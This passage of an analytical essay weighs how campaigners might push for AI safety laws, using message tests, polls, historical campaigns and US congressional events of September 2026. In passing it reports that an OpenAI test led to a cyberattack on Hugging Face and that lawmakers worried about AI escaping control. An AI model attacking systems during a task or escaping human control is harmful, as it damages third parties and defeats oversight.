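The rankings are a reason for the driver to start with a familiar harm if she wants a signature for AI regulation in general. They are a weaker guide if she wants support for a limit on superintelligence, because neither test measured whether people persuaded by arguments about jobs or power bills would support such a limit.

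Who hears a message could matter as much as which danger it describes. Trippenbach and colleagues divided their five-country survey sample into 20 groups and identified several that combined worry about AI with a habit of political action. One group, which they called World Guardians, represents about 31 million people who tend to vote, sign petitions and worry more about the wider world than about their own jobs. These groups unsurprisingly look promising, since the researchers chose them partly for being politically active. Nobody had yet tested whether approaching them produced more letters than approaching anyone else.

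### Three hundred marchers and 1,800 signatures

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* treats the gap between PauseAI's 300 marchers in London and the 1,800 signatures on the Pennsylvania data-centre petition as real-world confirmation of the trial's findings.

The London march is a poor measure of how many people will turn out over extinction, because it was also about other issues. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. Marchers talked about water use, data centres, corporate power and artists' livelihoods, and some speakers barely mentioned AI. Pull the Plug said 500 people attended over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. PauseAI's protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen. The broader coalition may have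 contributed to the growth, which would support the people who want to start with familiar harms, but the growth could also reflect increasing worry about AI in general.

Signing takes less effort than marching, so the roughly 30,000 people who had sent messages through ControlAI's campaigns in Britain and the United States are a fairer comparison. That is far more than 1,800, but it is only about one person in 14,000 across the two countries, and the Pennsylvania petition drew its supporters from a much smaller area.

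The aims also differed, since a council can refuse one building but cannot slow an industry that operates in many countries. A data-centre campaign shows how many people will act when they have a nearby target and a realistic chance of winning. A better test of the message would be to offer the same residents two petitions, one about the building and one about testing powerful AI, and count how many signed both.

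### Has worry about losing control fallen?

If warnings about extinction were putting people off, concern should have fallen as the warnings spread. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the Seismic Foundation found such a fall, with concern about losing control of AI dropping from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, citing the same Seismic research, wrote that this concern had held steady at around 60%.

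The claim of a fall is the less convincing of the two. Seismic's five-country survey took place in June 2025, so it can't show a trend on its own. The 67% presumably came from an earlier poll, which may have used different wording or asked people in different countries.

Repeating the same poll question is a better way to measure change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2025), a survey of about 5,600 American adults for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, also found more worry about AI in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023.

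Other polls seem to show an even steeper rise, but their figures should not be read as a single trend. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cited an October 2025 survey in which 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared in September 2026, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported two weeks later that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Someone can be concerned about such a threat without thinking it likely, so Quinnipiac's question would have drawn a higher figure even if nobody had changed their mind.

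In the United States, then, concern about extinction has risen since 2023, not halved, though it was roughly steady until about 2025. The evidence for Britain is less specific but suggests a similar trend. *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026) reports that attitudes to AI had become more negative over three years, based on a June survey of 2,055 adults. These polls do not show what happened in France, Germany or Poland.

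The warnings may not have caused the rise in concern, since AI itself changed a great deal in those years. People who are concerned also may not act. In the October 2025 survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, so many of those who feared AI presumably kept using it. Some of Devlin and colleagues' respondents were deliberately limiting their use of AI, but an MP wouldn't notice that kind of action.

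### Would extinction still come last?

Both message tests took place before September 2026, when public warnings from AI researchers brought extinction into the news. People who rejected the idea as strange in 2025 might take it more seriously after hearing it from several sources.

Polls taken that month suggest that other worries still came first. The Quinnipiac University Poll found Americans much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported concern about jobs, and found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Campaigners who ask for a permanent ban may therefore convince people of the danger without winning their support for the ban.

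These results fit the earlier rankings, but they measure worry rather than willingness to act. Later polls don't measure willingness to act either. AP-NORC asked in October whether AI was developing too fast, and YouGov asked a similarly general question in November in *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026). Repeating one of the message tests would give a much better answer and need not be expensive. Social Change Lab proposed spending about $13,000 to recruit participants for experiments in both Britain and the United States.

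## What puts a neglected risk on the agenda: campaigning or events?

In polls, Americans' concern about extinction from AI rose gradually for three years. Then, within a few days in September 2026, the subject was widely covered in the news and senators were discussing a bill. If political change usually comes in bursts like this, the work campaigners do in quieter months may matter mainly as preparation for them.

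### Problems, proposals and politics

The best-known account of these bursts is the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on his interviews with officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington in the late 1970s. Kingdon argued that three things develop more or less separately: the problems officials are worried about, the proposals specialists are working on, and political conditions such as the public mood or who controls Congress. Major change becomes likely when all three come together, in what he called a policy window. Windows seldom stay open for long, and while one is open somebody has to present a proposal as the answer to the problem. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. They can be senators, academics or lobbyists, and many have promoted the same proposal for years.

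A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws the attention of the public and officials to a problem at the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared the effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that earthquakes led Congress to discuss prevention more than hurricanes did, and he attributed this to the seismologists and engineers who had organised to ask for it. No comparable group had organised around hurricanes, so Congress talked mostly about relief.

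For a risk that could end civilisation, the focusing event has to be a near miss or a much smaller disaster, and campaigners can rarely bring one about. In Kingdon's and Birkland's accounts, campaigners matter mainly by having a proposal and some allies ready when such an event happens.

Suppose a suitable event has a one in ten chance of happening in any given year. If campaigners have drafted a bill and found sponsors, the event leads to a law 30% of the time, and otherwise 10% of the time. Their preparation then adds

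0.1 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.02

or two percentage points to each year's chance of a law. There is also a 35% chance that ten years go by without any event, leaving them with nothing to show for their work. This makes the theory convenient for campaigners, who can describe any fruitless decade as preparation. It is possible to check, though, whether lawmakers used the campaigners' text once an event came, or acted through members the campaigners had already won over.

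### The nuclear freeze and *The Day After*

Randall Forsberg began her career as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. By 1980 she was an arms researcher in Massachusetts, and that year she wrote a short proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randy Kehler and other local activists got the idea onto the ballot in part of western Massachusetts, where voters approved it on the day Ronald Reagan won the presidency. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution, and in June up to a million people demonstrated in New York. The resolution lost in the House that August by 204 votes to 202. After voters in nine states backed a freeze, the newly elected House passed a version of the resolution in May 1983 by 278 to 149. The Senate rejected the freeze at the end of October.

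ABC broadcast *The Day After* three weeks later, to about 100 million people. The film came too late to help the freeze pass Congress, and researchers who surveyed viewers before and after it found little change in their opinions about arms policy. This finding is evidence against Trippenbach and colleagues' belief that the film changed public opinion.

The film may have influenced Reagan, who saw it in October, before the broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), traced his change of tone to the film, a Pentagon briefing on plans for nuclear war, and a NATO exercise that Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations to attack. But Reagan had disliked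 nuclear weapons for years and had an election coming, and the treaty also needed Gorbachev's agreement.

Forsberg's proposal was simple enough to fit on a ballot paper, and the movement got Congress to vote on it. The campaign probably also pushed the administration to show more interest in negotiating. But President Reagan opposed the freeze, and his party held the Senate. Around seven in ten Americans told pollsters they supported a freeze, yet in 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who also supported it. Few of the freeze's supporters can have cared enough about it to let it decide their vote.

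### Looking for asteroids

Without a mass movement, astronomers got the American government to search for dangerous asteroids. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, which made impacts a respectable subject. Over the next decade the geologist Eugene Shoemaker and scientists such as David Morrison and Clark Chapman explained the danger to colleagues, the public and officials. In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide missed the Earth by less than twice the distance to the Moon, and astronomers noticed it only after it had passed. Congress asked NASA to study how to find such objects. Morrison led the study, which in 1992 recommended six new telescopes costing about $50 million, plus $10 million a year to run them.

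NASA didn't build them. Then, in July 1994, some 20 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark scars, some as wide as the Earth. While the fragments were still falling, the House science committee, chaired by George Brown, voted to have NASA plan a ten-year search for objects more than a kilometre wide that might hit the Earth. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids that size, and in 2011 it announced that it had succeeded.

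This sequence fits Kingdon's account closely. The scientists had a costed plan two years before the comet struck, and Brown, a committee chairman, already took the subject seriously. They also had advantages that few campaigns share, because the search cost only a few million dollars a year at first and no industry stood to lose money from it. Better digital cameras were making the work cheaper anyway, so NASA might have started a few years later even without the comet. Amateurs played a small part. David Levy, who discovered the comet with Shoemaker and his wife Carolyn, hunted comets as a hobby.

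### The Big Ask

Of these cases, the British climate campaign relied most on people writing to their representatives. In 2005 the environmental group Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, which called for a law requiring the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions every year. The campaign had a draft bill from the start, which an MP from each of the three main parties introduced in Parliament. Over the campaign, nearly 200,000 people contacted their MPs, or about 300 per MP. By late 2006, 412 of the 646 MPs had signed a motion supporting the bill.

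No disaster prompted Britain's Climate Change Act. David Cameron became Conservative leader in December 2005 and wanted voters to see his party as modern and green. In September 2006 he joined Friends of the Earth in calling for a climate bill, so the Labour government risked looking less green than the Conservatives. At the end of October the economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the Treasury, which concluded that climate change would cost far more than preventing it. Two weeks later the government announced a bill, which Bryony Worthington, a former Friends of the Earth campaigner, helped to write. It became law in November 2008, with hardly any MPs voting against it.

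Neil Carter and Mike Childs (2018) used Kingdon's model to study the campaign and concluded that Friends of the Earth had acted as a policy entrepreneur. Childs worked for Friends of the Earth, so he had an interest in that conclusion, but the records support much of it. The group's main proposal, legally binding limits on emissions, became central to the Act, although the government replaced annual targets with five-year budgets. The letters probably helped to persuade Cameron that the subject was worth competing over. Without that competition, the motion signed by 412 MPs might not have led to legislation, because such motions are not binding.

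### A vast event and a modest law

Covid did not transform pandemic policy, which suggests that focusing events are not enough on their own. The pandemic killed more than a million Americans and affected every voter, and proposals were ready. In January 2021 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former officials and politicians, published a plan to spend about $10 billion a year on preventing biological threats. That September the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years.

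Congress provided only a small part of the money. In December 2022 it passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which Senators Patty Murray and Richard Burr had negotiated. The Act created a White House office for pandemic preparedness but left out the independent commission on Covid that the two senators had first proposed. By 2025 the Trump administration had left the office largely unstaffed, and more than half the states had passed laws restricting what health officials could do in an emergency. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of talks, but put off the difficult rules on sharing pathogen samples and vaccines.

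Campaigners can take credit for part of the 2022 Act, but not for much more. Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group that had lobbied for far larger sums, lost its main backer when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a month before the Act passed.

Covid lasted too long to affect policy the way a comet strike would. By the time Congress considered prevention, it had already spent trillions of dollars on the emergency, and masks and vaccines had become partisan issues. Many people concluded that the government had done too much. Campaigners who wait for an event therefore cannot count on the public to draw the lesson they want from it.

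### How September 2026 unfolded

Congress had already missed one chance to regulate AI. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held forums with experts and company heads in 2023 and published a bipartisan plan in May 2024. According to Schumer, Senate Republicans abandoned the talks after that year's elections (Axios, *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review*, 2024). *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) faults him for doing much of this work in private. Hickok, Rotenberg and the student group Encode Justice had objected at the time. Open hearings might have failed too, since the election gave Republicans control of the Senate.

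Interest in legislation returned well before the public alarm. By May 2026 Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, had acknowledged AI's "very real downside risks" after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model (Raw Story, *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*). In July an OpenAI test led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. By the end of that month Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, were close to proposing a bill (Newsquawk, *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, citing Punchbowl News). Disagreements with Anthropic then delayed the bill. The company wanted it to require developers to disclose risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

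On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders announced that he would propose a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to do so.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic became news the following week. Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, wrote that those developing AI sincerely thought it might kill everyone before the decade was out, and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views on X. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that the story became far more explosive when Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

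Many commentators treated Hubinger's post as either a blunder or a marketing ploy, because Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. Others dismissed the political alarm, including Wimbish and Dayen (2026) in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*. Axios pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's own chief executive had given similar odds for years. On 14 September, after the heads of several large AI companies called for slower development, AI-related shares fell around the world.

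On 9 September OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that "The AI policy window is open, for now" and that the company intended to use it. The same day OpenAI emailed congressional offices asking them to pass a safety law. A day later, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Coxon's warning had jolted lawmakers who were still away from Washington, and that Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune might introduce their bill within a week.

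### What became of the bills

The three senators never reached that point before the election. Their draft would have placed a "duty of care" on AI developers, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Negotiators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof of those steps, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would also override state AI laws.

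That last provision put the senators at odds with groups that wanted a federal law. On 16 September a coalition organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to every senator, asking for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

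By then the senators were already disagreeing about how far to go, as Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, pursued a narrower bill that would require companies to have a "kill switch" under their own control. He planned to seek unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms. On 29 September, less than three weeks after the report that a bill was about to appear, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that their talks were at a standstill. In Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), Cruz said a committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

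Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September and introduced it as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would need the department's approval before deploying advanced systems. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

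Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence unusually broadly, including any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Most people use the word for AI well beyond human abilities. On the day Sanders announced his plan, OpenAI's president said that the company's new Astra model might already count as artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that equals people. If he was right, the ban could cover a product already on sale. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but a cautious lawmaker would find it hard to support a text this broad.

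Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill. Cappelletti also thought it faced long odds in a Republican Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that took the danger seriously and had signed the coalition's letter a week earlier, declined to support the bill. The group's Brendan Steinhauser told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary (*AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Supporters outside Congress have concentrated on finding more sponsors, which is the aim of *Congress*, a petition by the environmental group Food & Water Watch.

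An older bill shows that having sponsors from both parties can do little to advance a bill. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to put them through federal testing before release, much as the bus driver in Dayton wants, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the same day. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no later action, and only one of the committee's 28 members as a cosponsor.

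Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* reported that AI bills, including some on kill switches, were still waiting in committee. Any still there on 3 January will lapse when the new Congress begins, and members will have to reintroduce them.

### A new majority

Democrats won both chambers in November. According to Hickok and Rotenberg, more than half of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. That is far more than the share who named AI when Gallup asked an open question, but the exit poll question mentioned AI and grouped it with data centres, so the result can't show how many people voted out of concern about catastrophe.

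The election did make AI safety an issue in the contest for the Senate leadership. Senator Chris Van Hollen challenged Schumer, and on 19 November John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both asking for a plan to regulate AI from the first day. His letter named AI safety as one of three priorities for the next two years and suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen replied by promising compulsory independent evaluations and legal liability for developers, as Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. He evidently thought an AI plan would help him win over colleagues, but Schumer kept his post and announced his team on 3 December (Senate Democratic Caucus, *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress*, 2026).

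Control of committees probably matters more than these promises. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists inquiries that Democrats plan once they can issue subpoenas, although some concern business conduct rather than safety. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework for AI regulation that includes a role for federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). In the House, two Democrats and a Republican are launching a caucus on AI safety. But Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump can also veto any bill that passes, and he told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

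### Coxon, the briefings or the incidents?

Coxon's resignation is the obvious explanation for what changed in September, and it best explains the public attention. The extinction odds he publicised were not new, but millions of people reacted to them that week. Lawmakers' sense of urgency changed at the same time, and the coalition that wrote to the Senate cited whistleblowers as a reason to act.

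Coxon can't have caused the bills, however. Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune had nearly agreed on one in July. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, wrote that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for their bill, but Gold's original report, on which LaCasse drew, called it already "in-the-works". Sanders had announced his ban before the resignation became news. In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were working on their own bipartisan framework by August, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. Even after the warning, Cruz described the Senate bill as dealing with biological and nuclear threats, not with AI escaping control, which had caused much of the alarm.

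Years of briefings could explain why drafts existed. Advocacy groups were commenting on the Senate text within days, and the coalition had specific demands ready a week after Coxon's post. Dozens of members of Congress had already discussed advanced AI in public, and ControlAI had been briefing congressional offices for months. This fits Kingdon's account of preparation. But AI companies were commenting on the same draft, and nobody has shown that the lawmakers who acted were the ones campaigners had briefed. This explanation would be much stronger if briefed offices turned out to have acted sooner than similar offices that weren't briefed.

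The security incidents are the most likely explanation for the timing of the bills. Cruz was talking about risk after Mythos in the spring, and the July negotiations followed a series of worrying reports about what AI systems could do. Hawley demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and Gold reported that Sanders was arranging a briefing for senators because of recent incidents. Common Dreams presented the Sanders and Casar bill as a response to security failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But by the end of August, the incidents alone had not produced a bill or made extinction a common topic of conversation.

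California's legislature acted on AI risk without Coxon's warning. Its session ended on 31 August, before he became famous, and by mid-September Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 813, which provides for independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and a companion law on AI auditors. Congress could not pass such a law even after the warning.

Most likely, the incidents gave senators a problem to address, earlier work by campaigners, companies and congressional staff gave them drafts, and Coxon made the subject urgent for a few weeks. Political conditions were still unfavourable because the two parties disagreed about state laws and how far to go, and an election was eight weeks away.

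### Who can resign?

Few people can acquire the standing of an insider who resigns in protest. Coxon had worked at two leading AI companies and gave up a job at one of them, so readers had reason to think he meant what he wrote. A senior colleague who still worked there then confirmed it. If the driver in Dayton had posted the same sentences, hardly anybody outside her circle would have seen them.

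Even insiders can't count on this kind of response. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, and in 2024 Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Both made headlines, but neither led Congress to pass a safety law. Hinton's warning helped start the interest that faded in 2024. Coxon spoke after a summer of incidents, to people who had been using far more capable AI. The public may also pay less attention to the next resignation, now that this one is familiar.

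Someone without that standing has a hard choice about when to write. In a quiet month, her letter may be the only one an office receives about AI, but there is probably no bill for it to support. In a month like September, there is something specific to ask for, but thousands of other people are asking too. The first weeks of the new Congress may offer some of both advantages, because members will be reintroducing bills and looking for cosponsors. The driver could ask Sherrod Brown, Ohio's new senator, to cosponsor a testing bill before the committee decides which bills to consider.

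## Can speaking up make things worse?

If the bus driver asks Sherrod Brown to cosponsor a testing bill and he ignores her, she has lost an evening. Some critics think she could also make things worse. By Omid's estimates, a call to a senator could have a one-in-a-billion chance of delaying a catastrophe by a day. If the call also had a 0.9-in-a-billion chance of bringing the catastrophe a day closer, it would lose nine-tenths of its expected value. If the chance of harm were greater than the chance of benefit, the call would do more harm than good on average, and she shouldn't make it.

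### Does extinction crowd out other harms?

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, pointed out that they did so just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She argued that, whatever the executives believed, talk of extinction gave them a convenient way to avoid discussing the damage their products already do. In October, Ball complained in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had set the terms of the debate for years, and that journalists assumed the people who build AI must know best and rarely asked where their estimates came from.

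Both wrote mainly about the industry and its insiders. The driver has no data centre to divert attention from, but she could still help spread a message that suits the companies.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about an AI catastrophe make people care less about AI's present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI causing a catastrophe. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of one newspaper, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

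The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the headlines affected people's ratings of present harms, such as bias and job losses.

| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
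| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The −0.42, the only result that supports the critics, narrowly missed significance, and the third experiment, with 4,800 participants, did not replicate it. The fall could reflect a national difference, since only the second experiment included British people, but chance is at least as likely. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the study as a refutation of the distraction claim and argues that worries about AI tend to reinforce each other. Five of the six figures are positive, which fits that view, but four of those five could easily be due to chance.

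A survey also can't show what happens in a legislature. A respondent can give both extinction and job losses eight out of ten, but a committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't use that time to discuss chatbots and children. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

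There is mixed evidence from 2023 on whether warnings of extinction draw governments' and funders' attention away from present harms. After that spring's warnings, President Biden's executive order in October covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks, and ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with extreme dangers. The warnings of September 2026 did not stop voters from rejecting data centres in nearly every local ballot two months later. Counting the hours that congressional committees spent on present harms and on catastrophic risks before and after those warnings would be a better test than another survey.

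### How climate change became partisan

Campaigners can lose half their potential supporters if voters come to see a risk as the other party's cause. Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that this happened with climate change in the United States. They combined nearly 200 polls, taken between 1986 and 2014, with measures of what politicians were saying in the news. According to Big Think's summary, Republican voters became more sceptical after Democratic politicians spoke up for climate science, but changes in voters' opinions did not predict what the politicians said next. In an experiment with nearly 3,000 adults, hearing about the science from a politician also made some people more sceptical.

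The order of events makes it unlikely that politicians were simply reacting to voters, but something else could have driven both. A climate bill in Congress, for example, would put Democrats in the news and prompt its opponents to advertise. The Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* sets out the rival explanation, that conservatives and industry spent decades misleading the public. Merkley and Stecula reply that there is little evidence this campaign reached many voters.

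Not all scientific subjects divide people this way. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that American conservatives' doubts about global warming came largely from what politicians and commentators said, but their doubts about evolution did not. If opinion on AI forms as it did on global warming, the driver's conversations are unlikely to make the subject partisan, though a campaign that recruits politicians from only one party might.

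Neither party yet has a clear advantage on AI. In mid-September 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more on the issue. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant lead for Democrats. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll from the end of that month in which 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

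Voters have begun to divide by party. Labow reported that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The gap was about as wide in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. This reverses the earlier pattern. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that conservatives were more wary than liberals, and in 2023 they were slightly more worried about AI ending humanity.

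So far, though, AI differs from climate, where Republicans grew more sceptical. Conservatives' worry about AI has barely changed since 2023, and the gap opened because liberals' worry grew. In January, Democrats take control of Congress and will be in the news more often with plans to regulate AI. If Merkley and Stecula's explanation also applies to AI, Republican concern should then start to fall.

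Republicans and Democrats disagree more about what to do than about the danger. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but they differed on the environment and on competing with other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether to slow down if it meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead of China. Ortutay and Sanders reported for the Associated Press that Trump opposes a slowdown for the same reason. The driver would probably persuade a Republican neighbour more easily by talking about human control than about slowing down. She could also mention that Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill closest to what she wants.

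### Blocked roads and quiet conversations

Most of the recent evidence on whether activists damage their own cause comes from climate protests. Jarren Nylund and colleagues had 178 Australian students and 511 British adults read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade in which activists also sprayed paint. According to Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), readers thought the blockaders were less moral than the people at the rally and supported them less. Yet in the British experiment, which asked more detailed questions, people who read about the blockade were more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it.

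A protest can also draw attention to a problem while making its own demand less popular. The University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025) describes experiments by the political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt in which some participants read a news article about a disruptive protest. These participants were 10 to 19 percent more likely than others to name climate change as a major issue. But those who read about activists blocking a Danish road to stop new motorways became more likely to support the motorways.

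*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* (Vandeweerdt) reports preliminary results from a larger trial, in which 2,573 people each read one of 100 real British news articles about disruptive protests. Support for environmental policies was about three percentage points higher among these readers than among 649 people who read nothing, but the share who considered themselves environmentalists was about five points lower.

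Other experiments found that extreme protests can also reduce support for the cause itself. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested four kinds of protest on 8,001 French adults, from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The extreme tactics reduced support for both the activists and climate policies, with larger drops for more extreme tactics. *The activist's dilemma* (2020) found a similar loss of support for the cause in five of six experiments, on subjects that included animal rights and abortion.

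These experiments capture people's reactions soon after reading something. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) followed a real campaign over three years. Just Stop Oil disrupted British roads, museums and sports events to press the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. In a survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of the group but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted. Only 16% of the public liked it, but worry about climate change held steady. Support for banning new licences fell in 2023 and had recovered by early 2025. Berglund and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the Conservative government's arguments about energy security, though ministers also used the group to attack the Labour Party's plan for a ban.

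An earlier and much larger protest had better results. Kenward and Brick (2024), in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, surveyed a national sample before, during and after Extinction Rebellion blocked central London junctions for ten days in 2019. Environmental concern rose, and people did not become more divided about the environment. Kenward belonged to Extinction Rebellion, which commissioned the data collection, but the group published the data for others to check.

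None of these studies examined a conversation between two coworkers. The driver isn't disrupting anyone, and Vandeweerdt says that activism without disruption causes no backlash but gets hardly any coverage. Being associated with people who block roads could still hurt her. Nylund suggested that support for climate action may survive unpopular protests because the issue is already so familiar. Fewer people have settled views on AI, and fewer still on engineered pathogens, so a disruptive group might be the first thing people connect with either subject.

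### When the disaster doesn't arrive

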